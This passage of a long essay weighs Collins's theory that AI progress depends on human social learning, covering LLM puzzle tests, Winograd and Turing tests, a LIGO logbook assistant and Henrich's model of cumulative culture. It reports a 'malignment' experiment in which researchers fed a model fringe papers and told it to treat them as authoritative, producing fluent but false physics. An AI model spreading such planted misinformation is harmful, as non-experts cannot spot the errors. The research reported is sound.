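The wording is a bigger problem. The prompt names a game in which the aim is to win a car, with no indication that the survivors want anything else. A system that assumed the usual aim answered correctly under that assumption. The people had just heard the original puzzle and its solution, so the apocalypse would have stood out as the one new detail and probably looked like a hint. Two of the ten people put the odds at 50:50, a mistake that none of the models made. In a fairer comparison, people and models would get the same introduction and be asked what the contestant is likely to want.

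The models are also old by now. Collins and Thorne predicted that newer ones would solve the puzzle within a year or two because it would enter the written record, so a newer model's success would settle little. Later tests with new material have had mixed results. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people in unfamiliar games, but those games have fixed rules and do not depend on what anyone values.

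In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) describe a test on which models did less well. Collins asked a panel of models to write up a detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a 10-solar-mass neutron star spiralling into a 1,000-solar-mass black hole. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models pointed this out. None pointed out that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO's search to find. Collins presented the detection as fact and asked only for a paper, but a good junior physicist would have objected.

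### Whether the theory can fail

When a model fails on a new puzzle, Collins and Thorne blame the lack of human writing about it. When a later model succeeds, they credit new human writing or a correction by hand. Together, these explanations could account for any result on a published puzzle. *Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Gothenburg paper, tested Collins's theory against progress in self-driving cars and game-playing programs. It made the related criticism that he resisted the idea that a machine could absorb anything equivalent to human social experience.

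A referee of Collins's 2024 article called it out of date because a newer ChatGPT no longer invented books for him. Collins answered that improved performance was not enough without knowing how the company had achieved it, since a programmer could fix book titles by checking them against a catalogue. His demand is reasonable, and secretive companies often don't meet it, but their secrecy is not evidence for his explanation.

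To separate the possibilities, researchers could train two models on the same text, all written before April 2025, and give only one of them long practice in reasoning. If only that model identified the goat's new value, human writing about the puzzle could not be the cause.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* contains a small result of this sort. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably few people had written about that. Collins and Thorne call the success a puzzle, and it is the best evidence in their paper against their own account.

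They also state their thesis in a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one allows that better designs and training improve models, and says only that new human writing explains some sudden gains on particular kinds of question. The stronger one, in their conclusion, is that models seem to get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer". The mathematics of 2026 contradicts the stronger version, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to learn from.

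Collins and Thorne see no reason why the kind of machine that masters games with fixed rules could not contribute at the frontier of a "hypernormal" science. This is their term for a field in which researchers agree so completely about assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology.

Mathematics looks like a good candidate, since mathematicians agree almost entirely about what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne say that hypernormal work is limited only by time and resources, not by a need for creativity. The strange new code that Moshkovitz found in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not fit that description. They also write that any field in which computers produce new knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal". That claim is true by definition unless somebody classifies the fields beforehand.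 Collins did name some in 2024, when he expected machines to threaten human superiority in parts of molecular biology and chemistry, but he did not mention mathematics there.

The distinction works better if it is about whether a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for arguments that reach a right answer or pass a formal check, so the model can get better at proving theorems without any new human writing, much as AlphaZero got better at Go by playing itself. No program can check whether physicists should spend a month on a strange paper, and physicists themselves may take years to find out. If so, a system could prove famous theorems and still judge fringe papers badly.

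### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) reaches a view close to Collins's from a different starting point. It classes models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number and loses most of the detail. A model condenses a huge body of text, also with losses, and can rearrange it too. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

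Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind, and regards language models as "a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues argue that more data and computing power will not turn a model into an intelligent agent, which perceives a changing world, acts on it, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. A model, they say, only samples text and has no conception of truth. They accept that a future machine could have an agent's abilities, since brains do, and they point to robotics as a field where people are trying to build one.

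Farrell and colleagues' description fits the agents of 2026 less well than it fits a model that only predicts text. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else is acting on a small world and revising its beliefs about it. "Retrieval" also poorly describes finding a new proof. Their point about goals is better supported, since OpenAI's staff gave the company's model its list of 4,000 open problems.

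The two categories may overlap. A schoolteacher is an intelligent agent and also passes on culture, and a technology that let anyone draw on what a whole society knows could do a great deal of intellectual work without being an agent. For human-level AI, how much of the new thinking people would still have to supply matters more than which category a model belongs to. Farrell and colleagues, like Collins and Thorne, expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare or absent in their training data.

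### The predictions of 2018

Around the time of his book, Collins wrote an article for The Conversation, *Turing Test*, in which he recalled that every computer "failed miserably" in a 2016 contest. He saw "no obvious route" to a machine that could pass a properly demanding test. We can check these claims against later results.

The contest used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the two sentences differ by only a word or two, such as "small" and "large", but the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. Each system sees one sentence of the pair, picked at random, and chooses between two answers, so guessing scores 50%. No system did much better than that in 2016. Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team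 reached 90.1% that November.

These scores slightly overstate the systems' ability because they include lucky guesses. If a system can reliably answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at even odds, it scores k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 90.1% then corresponds to reliably answering about 80% of the questions, and 72.5% to 45%. Even so, systems went from reliably answering almost none of the questions to four fifths of them within about three years, using the same general methods that Collins had thought inadequate.

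Davis and Morgenstern helped develop the test in the hope that it would measure common sense, but they and their co-authors now conclude that solving the schemas does not show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and ignore the larger problem of understanding. If they are right, Collins was wrong about the puzzles but could still be right about the point he used them to illustrate.

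Collins's other example was translation, and by 2024 he himself credited neural networks with a great leap forward in "competent language translation". A system that solves the trophy schema also has what it needs to choose the right French pronoun, though translating cricketing terms such as "short leg" is a separate problem.

The results of Turing tests depend heavily on how researchers run them. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an early version of the study that included ELIZA, used Turing's original form in a randomised test of GPT-4.5 and a large Llama model. In earlier tests of that form, participants had identified older language models more than 90% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. People needed more than five minutes to decide, which supports Collins's complaint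 that Turing had allowed too little time. But Temtsin used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the longer conversations may not explain the whole difference.

Neither experiment used the test that Collins prefers. Collins (1997) argued in *The editing test for the deep problem of AI* that every problem in AI is a version of one deep problem, how to make a computer learn from its surroundings, including its social surroundings, as people do. His editing test was meant to show whether anyone had solved it. A machine that passed against top copy-editors would meet his standard, and the results so far fall short. Still, progress on schemas, translation and ordinary Turing tests makes "no obvious route" hard to defend.

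### Who chooses what the model reads

Collins thinks a good upbringing limits what a learner is exposed to. Several groups have tested something like this by controlling which documents a model consults.

Collins and his co-authors deliberately restricted a model to work outside the mainstream. Two physicists chose ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, an archive for such work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each topic. The team loaded each set into a version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1 and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to cite anything that led back to viXra. They did not retrain the model.

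The physicists then marked each answer to 11 basic questions out of ten. Standard GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, averaging about 7.9. The altered versions wrote just as fluently but scored between 0 and 2 in nearly every case. One altered version said that LIGO's signals were real but not ripples in spacetime. Collins and colleagues call such tampering "malignment", and say that the non-physicists among them could not have spotted the errors.

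The danger to the public is real, but the experiment is weak evidence about a model's judgement. The model followed its instructions, and a student told to answer from ten bad papers would write much the same. The markers had also chosen the bad papers. The unaltered model's score is more informative, because nobody had told GPT-5.1 which archive to trust and its answers still agreed with the mainstream. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the mainstream's dominance of technical material online, so on settled questions the written record already reflects much of the community's verdict.

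Unsettled questions are harder. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested six AI systems on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Physicists have argued since 1986 about why certain copper compounds do this at unusually high temperatures. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions, and specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written each one. Four systems searched the web. The other two drew on 1,726 experimental papers, most of them from the references of 15 review articles that the specialists had recommended.

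NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents its user supplies, did best on balance, completeness and evidence. The web-searching systems tended to cite popular articles and mix speculation with accepted results. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) reports that one of them, Gemini, also made the top three for balance and completeness. NotebookLM's result still fits Collins's idea that a narrower education can be a better one. The specialists passed on much of their judgement about what to read just by naming 15 articles.

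The restricted systems still made mistakes that a specialist would not. When asked for evidence of a "quantum critical point", a change of state that would occur at absolute zero, they overlooked relevant experiments in their collection because the papers never used the phrase. They also repeated an early finding without mentioning that later papers in the collection had revised it. The systems dated from December 2024, and Guo and colleagues say the evaluation is no longer up to date.

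Newer work suggests that models can recover a good deal of a field's unwritten understanding of its rival explanations. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model score about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity, from 0 to 5, for their support of each of nine rival explanations. About 5,400 papers supported at least one. The scores followed the field's known history, with support shifting as physicists discovered new families of materials. They also linked each explanation to the experiments that specialists use to test it. On a sample of 50 papers, rewording the instructions made little difference, but changing the model made more.

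This map still covered only opinions that had already won attention. Cheng and colleagues kept only the most cited tenth of each year's papers, so thousands of physicists had done the first round of sorting. Specialists also refined the list of explanations and wrote 25 examples for the model to follow. Collins and Thorne are concerned with an earlier stage, when a new idea has no citations and specialists decide in informal conversation whether it deserves any.

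### Access or method

If models misjudge frontier science only because they lack access to scientists' conversations, people could give them that access. If they would still misjudge it with a complete record of those conversations, they need a better way of learning or reasoning.

The physicists Collins studied have built a system that helps separate these possibilities. LIGO's staff record daily problems and repairs in electronic logbooks, which are less formal than papers and closer to shop talk. *MARVEL* (Mukund, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searches these logbooks along with theses, papers and technical documents. Staff move on, and similar faults tend to return months or years later, so an old entry can save a newcomer a long investigation. According to a plain-language account from the researchers' institute, the bottleneck is finding the right information,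 not intelligence.

The assistant has a standard mode, which looks up relevant passages once, and a slower one called DeepSearch, which splits a question into smaller ones and follows up the most promising. At each step DeepSearch picks the sub-question n with the highest value of

X̄ₙ + c √(ln Nₚ / Nₙ)

X̄ₙ is the average score of the answers found along that branch, Nₙ is how often the program has visited it, and Nₚ is how often it has visited the question above. The first term is larger for branches that have scored well, the second is larger for branches that have rarely been visited, and c sets the balance between them. An engineer with ten years at the site would remember where to look, but DeepSearch has to keep trying places.

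The team compared both modes with GPT-4o mini, a small general model from 2024. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, DeepSearch tied with it on questions from published papers, at 0.73 each, and beat it on logbook questions by 0.52 to 0.13. GPT-4o mini had also helped to write the questions, which makes it an odd choice of judge, but a second judge agreed about the logbooks. On the same 135 logbook questions, that judge gave these scores for accuracy:

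| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 |
| MARVEL, standard mode | 0.34 |
| MARVEL, DeepSearch | 0.42 |

The first improvement comes largely from access to the documents, though the two systems also use different language models. The second is equally large and comes from method alone, because both modes use the same documents and model. Even the better mode scored below one half on questions that Mukund and colleagues built from passages in the logbooks, though better models would presumably score higher. These results cover only public logbooks, so nobody can infer from them how much more is in private logbooks or in conversations that were never recorded in one.

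The other experiments also show both kinds of gap. The superconductivity systems improved when specialists chose their reading, but they missed connections between papers they already had. The models that accepted a neutron star of 10 solar masses also had access to the fact they needed, since the mass limit is in textbooks, but they failed to use it. Access to the physicists' meetings might not have fixed that. The most clearly social part of Collins's case concerns knowledge that nobody has written down, and the experiments have tested this part least.

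It is becoming easier to give models access to what closed groups know but have not published, and models that help with research inside AI companies already work with some of this knowledge. Collins and Thorne accept that a model could join the gravitational-wave physicists and learn from their talk, as Collins did. They think it would still lack the general training in physics that comes before specialising, which Collins also lacks. They also warn against feeding models large amounts of speech without regard to its source, because scientists keep their own conversations reliable by controlling who takes part. That is a reason to choose carefully whose conversations a model learns from, but it does not show that a machine could not learn from them.

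They even propose using models for experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with people. Researchers could train one model on a family's speech, then school material, then the talk of a research group, and train a second on the same words in random order. Both could then read a batch of new papers and choose which ones to follow up, before the specialists announced their own choices. If the first model's choices matched the specialists' much more closely than the second's did, the order of training would have mattered, as Collins believes. If both did equally well, models would have been lacking the words themselves, not the order.

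## How groups build knowledge that no individual could invent

Collins mainly asks how a newcomer learns what a society already knows. Researchers who study cultural evolution ask how the society came to know it, since people everywhere depend on skills that hardly anyone could have worked out alone. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) gives the example of foragers in Tierra del Fuego, who made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools were used only to make arrows. Small errors in straightening the shaft or attaching the feathers greatly affected how well the arrow worked.

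Cumulative culture is the build-up of skills over generations until they exceed what one person could invent. People cut off from it can do surprisingly little. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, point to the many explorers who had brains as large as anyone's but died in unfamiliar places because they didn't know how to live there.

### The ratchet and the collective brain

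Groups can build knowledge this way without planning it. One person makes a fishing net and others copy it. Most of the copies are a little worse, because the learners miss or forget details, but now and then a mistake, an experiment or a bright idea produces a better net. The next learners tend to copy whoever catches the most fish. Some combine the mesh from one net-maker with the knots from another. After many rounds of copying, the nets may be far better than any that a single person would have designed from scratch.

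In the early 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues compared this process to a ratchet, a wheel that turns forwards but cannot slip back. Faithful copying preserves each improvement until somebody adds the next one. Tomasello largely credits teaching and learners' willingness to conform, because both keep a practice stable long enough for others to improve it.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a laboratory experiment in which psychologists had groups of four build towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. The towers got taller even though the experimenters kept replacing members with newcomers. But one patient person could probably build just as high, so the experiment doesn't show that a group can get further than an individual.

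Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society linked by this kind of learning a "collective brain". They argue that an invention doesn't depend on a lone genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular neuron. They trace new ideas to luck, small improvements and recombination, which joins ideas that had been separate. Charles Goodyear learned how to harden rubber when some of it accidentally touched a hot stove. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had both read Thomas Malthus and travelled among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they picked these examples, and nobody has yet traced the origins of a random sample of inventions.

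Contact between groups gives them more techniques to recombine. If two isolated villages each have ten techniques, with none in common, each village has 45 possible pairs, for a total of 90. If the villages meet, they have 20 techniques and 190 possible pairs. Most of those pairs will be useless, but neither village alone could have made the useful ones among the extra 100.

The comparison with a brain understates what individuals can do, because a person, unlike a neuron, can think a great deal alone. It is therefore an open question how much of cumulative culture depends on the person and how much on the network. Henrich's model is a good place to start because its formula includes both.

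### The smallest group that can keep a skill

Suppose N people practise a skill and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Most learners fall short. The most common shortfall is α, and β measures how widely the results spread. Henrich modelled the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, so a few learners surpass the person they copied.

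The average of a Gumbel curve is 0.577β above its most common value, so the average learner falls short by α − 0.577β. The best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation therefore climbs from the old average to the best person's level, then slips back by the average copying loss. The change in average skill is:

Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

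Skill holds steady when the two terms on the right cancel out, which happens at a group size of:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

| Difficulty of copying, α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

The skill improves in a larger group but decays in a smaller one, even if everyone there tries hard and always copies the right person. An occasional genius doesn't prevent this decay, because most of what the genius adds is lost when others copy the skill.

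Each added person helps less than the last. Doubling the group adds 0.69β to each generation's progress, whether it grows from ten to twenty or from one million to two million. Making the skill easier to copy helps much more, since a fall of 2 in α/β cuts the number of learners needed by a factor of more than seven. It also helps if learners make different mistakes, because the next generation can then copy the best result, whereas a mistake that every learner makes lowers the skill.

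Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, 200 km to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had become rarer in Tasmania's archaeological record and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich calculated that Tasmania had about 800 learners, from an estimated population of 4,000, by leaving out children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different skills. By his formula, a skill with an α/β of 8 needs about 1,670 learners to avoid decaying. It would improve with 4,000 learners and decay with 800, while simpler skills would improve with either number. That would fit the Tasmanians' stone tools, which became finer.

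Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They say that bone points are the only artefact archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder. If that is right, they lost a simple skill and kept more complex ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. Henrich had also cited the disappearance of fish bones about 3,800 years ago, but he acknowledged a rival theory that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. When he and eight co-authors replied to Vaesen, they left the discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper. The Tasmanian case is too disputed to be strong evidence.

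The critics also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most successful person. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and they cite simulations in which group size doesn't matter if learners copy only their parents or only the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that learners start with their parents, then switch if they see somebody more successful. For example, Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters.

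A little of this switching is enough for a large group to sustain a skill. Suppose a share p of the N learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, with the same losses. The pN learners who copy the best person can sustain the skill by themselves if pN is above the threshold. If half the learners copy the best person, a skill that needed 83 people will need at most 167, and if only one in ten does, it will need at most about 830. Henrich's original calculation found that the threshold didn't change, but it assumed that nothing is lost in copying a parent. Both sides agree that group size won't produce any accumulation if nobody copies anyone more successful than their parents.

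### Groups in the laboratory

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size on 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game. Nets were harder to make but earned more points. The students played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Between rounds, they could see the other players' scores and watch how one of those players had built a design. The team concluded that larger groups did better.

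Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The data are hard to interpret partly because a group of 16 makes 240 attempts in 15 rounds, while a pair makes only 30. The larger group will usually produce the best single net even if nobody copies anybody, so the result depends on what is measured and how the analysis adjusts for the extra attempts.

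Another experiment, summarised in *Data from: Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2021), varied the number of people each learner could copy. In the first part, beginners learned to use an image-editing program, and their work became the teaching material for the next beginners, over ten generations of learners. Skill improved from one generation to the next when learners could study five predecessors, but not when they could study only one. The second part began with people trained to be experts at tying knots. Skill fell over the generations in both conditions, but it fell faster when each learner had only one person to copy.

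The learners with five predecessors borrowed from the best one and also from the next best, which Henrich's formula leaves out. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) reports a similar pattern with puzzles. The number of pieces solved rose over the generations when people saw three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not when they saw only one.

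In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, an experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. The planes flew further over the generations when each person had one earlier plane-maker to learn from, but not when they had two or four. People who worked alone improved about as much as those with one person to learn from. Larger groups produced more variety and better planes to copy, but participants didn't make good use of them, perhaps because they couldn't hold several designs in memory.

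Whether a group helps seems to depend on the task. People can improve a paper plane on their own by throwing it and adjusting the folds, but they are less likely to discover a good knot that way. Even on Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, the most connected network is not always the best. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes an experiment in which groups searched for the best combination of ingredients for a virtual medicine. Partly connected groups found good new combinations more effectively than fully connected ones, because their separate parts preserved different solutions long enough for the group to combine them.

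### Fishing gear in the Pacific

Generations in laboratory experiments last minutes, so researchers have also looked for the effect in real societies. Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared the fishing gear that people in ten Pacific island groups used at the time of early European contact. In their scoring, as the science writer Matt Ridley explains it, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16 because it had 16 working parts. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that islands with small populations had simpler gear. Islands in closer contact with others also tended to have more tools and more complex ones.

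Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact. Two earlier studies of peoples on continents had found no effect of population size, but nobody knew how much those peoples had learned from their neighbours. Ten island groups are still a small sample. Another factor, such as better farmland, may also both increase a population and give it more time and materials for making tools.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* used a larger sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools for getting food and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The result held after the researchers allowed for the risk of food shortages, another common explanation for complex tools.

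Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and one of farming and herding groups, supported population size. In five of the other six, tool complexity was linked to environmental risk, sometimes along with how often a group moved. Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory is about the number of people who share information. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a learning network of thousands. This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can explain away any small group with complex tools by supposing that it had outside contacts. Settling the dispute requires more studies that measure contact directly.

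Vaesen and colleagues offer another explanation of the positive results. Large societies can support specialists, and a full-time carpenter gets more practice than someone who also has to fish, farm and build. This would undermine Henrich's formula but not the idea that the obstacle is social, because nobody can be a full-time carpenter unless others grow the food. The studies that favour environmental risk are a bigger problem for that idea. If people make complex tools mainly because their food supply is uncertain, then the size of their society is not the main reason.

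### A puzzle box for three species

Group size does not seem to be the whole explanation, because large groups of other clever animals have not built up technology. In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same kind of puzzle box to children aged three and four, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals got carrot, apple and then grapes, and the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

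After two and a half hours, 15 of the 35 children had reached the third stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached it after 30 hours, and no capuchin had after 53 hours. Dean's team then took a female from each of four more chimpanzee groups, trained her to solve the whole box and put her back. Her companions could now watch an animal that knew the solution, but they still did not do much better.

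The children treated the box as a shared task. They gave one another 23 clear instructions, such as "push that button there", and 215 stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins never taught each other or voluntarily shared food. Nine of the 15 children who finished had received instruction, compared with one of the other 20. All 15 had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly copied what they saw others do. None of these applied to seven of the eight children who solved nothing.

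Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity drove the children's success. They argue that a cleverer child might copy better, but that cleverness doesn't explain why other children would teach that child or give them stickers. Cleverness might still explain this indirectly, since a keen child who stays near the box gets more practice and more chances to receive help. All the children worked in groups, so the study can't show how many would have reached the last stage alone.

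Every instruction used words, which these children had learned from other people. The experiment therefore can't cleanly separate inborn ability from upbringing, and neither can Herrmann and colleagues' comparison of toddlers with apes. But the chimpanzees' failure to learn from a trained companion is hard to explain by their society, because the experimenters had given them an expert to learn from.

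Animals have simple versions of what the children did. Chimpanzees use three to five tools in sequence to gather honey, according to *The origins of human cumulative culture*. The chimpanzees of the Taï forest in Ivory Coast have 16 tools with 30 parts in all, or about 1.9 parts per tool. The Hadza of Tanzania, who have the simplest toolkit of any living hunter-gatherers, have 39 tools with 92 parts, or about 2.4 per tool. That gap is smaller than one might expect, but the Hadza combine things much more freely, and some of their arrows contain up to nine materials.

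In 2024 biologists reported that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although no bee had solved it alone. Another experiment reported that year found that chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary could do the same with a task that none had worked out in three months. So animals can learn a skill they could not invent, at least when people train the first demonstrator. Neither experiment showed the animals adding a further step of their own, which the ratchet also requires.

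### How much the inventor contributes

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that people can improve a technique without understanding why it works, and that lucky accidents benefit people whose society has prepared them. They disagree with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that complex innovations arise when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and makes something. Many people would similarly object that the emphasis on copying leaves out the inventor. But the inventor Goodyear recognised what the hot stove had done because a rubber company had already told him what was wrong with its product.

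Goodyear still had to notice, and many people at the company knew about the problem. Some students of cultural evolution now think their field has neglected this side of the process. Singh and Derex argue in *Beyond social learning* that the emphasis on social learning has distracted researchers from the other mechanisms by which culture evolves, though Derex himself ran the best-known experiment on group size. *Not by transmission alone* similarly argues for studying the thinking behind inventions, since selection can only work on what somebody has invented.

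In Henrich's model, individual reasoning can improve skills without a large group. If learners can reason about what they copy, α gets smaller, and once it falls below 0.577β, average skill rises even when N is one, as in a single chain of people each learning from the last. Henrich accepts that this can happen with simple skills but thinks it is rare, because people soon make the obvious improvements and the rest are hard to work out. He draws partly on his time among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose blowguns, bows and medicines depend on a great deal of inherited know-how.

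The argument is convincing for a bow, whose maker has no theory of elasticity and can test only a few designs in a lifetime. It is weaker for mathematics, where someone who has learned a proof can sometimes find a shorter one by thought alone and be sure it is correct. The number of people a field needs may therefore depend on how well its members can check a new idea without trying it out.

Culture also makes individuals better at reasoning. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that some knowledge makes other knowledge easier to acquire, as discrete mathematics does for programming. The Nicaraguan homesigners who had no list of number words lacked this kind of tool. Much of what looks like individual ingenuity is therefore technique learned from others, though someone still has to apply it to solve new problems.

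A person can also absorb only so much inherited knowledge. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* discusses a model by Alex Mesoudi in which more advanced skills take longer to learn. As knowledge grows, each generation spends longer catching up and has less time left to add to it. Societies have eased this problem with better teaching, writing and specialisation, but people must still spend many years learning before they can contribute to a field.

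### Why only humans took off

The best evidence for a social bottleneck is how far human abilities have grown while brains stayed much the same. Muthukrishna and Henrich recount how people left Africa about 60,000 years ago and had settled most of the world's major ecosystems, from deserts to frozen tundra, by about 12,000 years ago. Genetic change helped a little, but the settlers relied mainly on new tools and customs. Their descendants, with brains of about the same size, built gravitational-wave detectors. If the same kind of brain can do much more in one society than in another, the society must have been limiting what it could do.

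On a longer timescale, the evidence points to the importance of individual brains. Our ancestors' brains tripled in size over the last few million years, and human brains are now about 3.5 times as large as chimpanzees'. Chimpanzees also live in groups, learn from one another and, as Henrich notes, tend to have more traditions where they have more contact beyond close kin. They had the beginnings of a collective brain, but it did not develop as ours did. Dean and colleagues left group size out of their comparison because a large network can help only animals that already have the mental abilities to use it.

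Henrich's formula is consistent with both findings. Suppose, with invented figures, that α/β for a moderately complex tool is 12 when chimpanzees copy it and 6 when humans do. Chimpanzees would need a network of about 91,000 learners to keep the tool, far more than any of their communities contains, while humans would need 227. Chimpanzees are limited by how they copy, so connecting a few more communities would not help. Once a species copies well enough for ordinary groups to pass the threshold, though, more contact between groups can bring more complex skills within reach, and network size becomes the limit.

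Muthukrishna and Henrich simulated on a computer how a species might cross this threshold, and found that it did so only under narrow conditions. Its members had to copy accurately, and their ancestors had to be good at learning by themselves, since otherwise nobody would have known anything worth copying. The species also had to live in sociable groups, without a few individuals producing most of the offspring. The first two conditions concern individual ability, although company and teaching also improve copying.

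Human ancestors kept evolving after culture began. Tools and cooking gave them more calories, which supported larger brains that could hold more know-how. Some of the abilities that now distinguish a human baby from a young chimpanzee probably evolved because earlier generations learned from one another. An engineer who starts with a finished learner can skip that history, but still has to supply the abilities it produced.

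Society can therefore be the bottleneck, as Collins claims, only for a learner that is already past the threshold. Chimpanzees are not past it. Language models are harder to place. They have learned much of the knowledge that humans have accumulated, and in 2026 they added proofs of their own. But a model with frozen parameters does not keep what it discovers, so its developers have to save the result and train the next model on it.

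Engineers can copy a trained model exactly, which makes both α and β zero in Henrich's formula. The formula then gives no change in skill, even for a million identical models that only copy one another. To improve, the models would need to differ or to reason beyond what they had copied, and something would have to select the better results.

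## How interacting learners create new things to learn

AI has advanced largely by training on more data, and people produced nearly all of it. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that the bottleneck is moving from absorbing data to generating it. Data here means anything a system can learn from, including the result of an experiment or an opponent's unexpected move. They think living things have always generated such data by interacting, and that AI systems could do the same.

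This is a more technical social claim than Collins's. He asks how a machine could join a human society, whereas they ask how machines could form a society whose members keep giving one another new things to learn, which is closer to level V on his scale. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *The SocialAI School*. They observe that research on groups of artificial learners mostly studies how a culture might emerge, and want more work on how a machine could enter an existing one.

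### A learner on its own

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues illustrate the limits of a fixed dataset with the double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two narrow slits and forms bright and dark bands on a screen. They say that an algorithm trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the bands. This claim is too strong, because Thomas Young, who described the experiment in the early 1800s, reasoned from the behaviour of sound and water waves. But others thought light was a stream of particles, so someone had to do the experiment to find out. Young needed a light source and a screen, so the example shows that a learner needs contact with the world, but not that it needs other learners. Mathematics can produce new knowledge even without that contact, since a new theorem can follow from axioms that everyone already has.

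Reinforcement learners generate their own data by acting, but in a small world that never changes, they settle on the same actions in the same situations and see nothing new. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, give the example of someone alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to place stones all along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones creates a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

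In a larger world, by contrast, rewards can be too hard to find. If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row from four options each, a learner choosing at random will find it about once in a trillion attempts, and until then it has nothing to reinforce. Engineers can build a series of easier worlds leading up to the hard one, but this is slow. Leibo and colleagues call the shortage of good worlds "the problem problem".

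### How rare cases disappear

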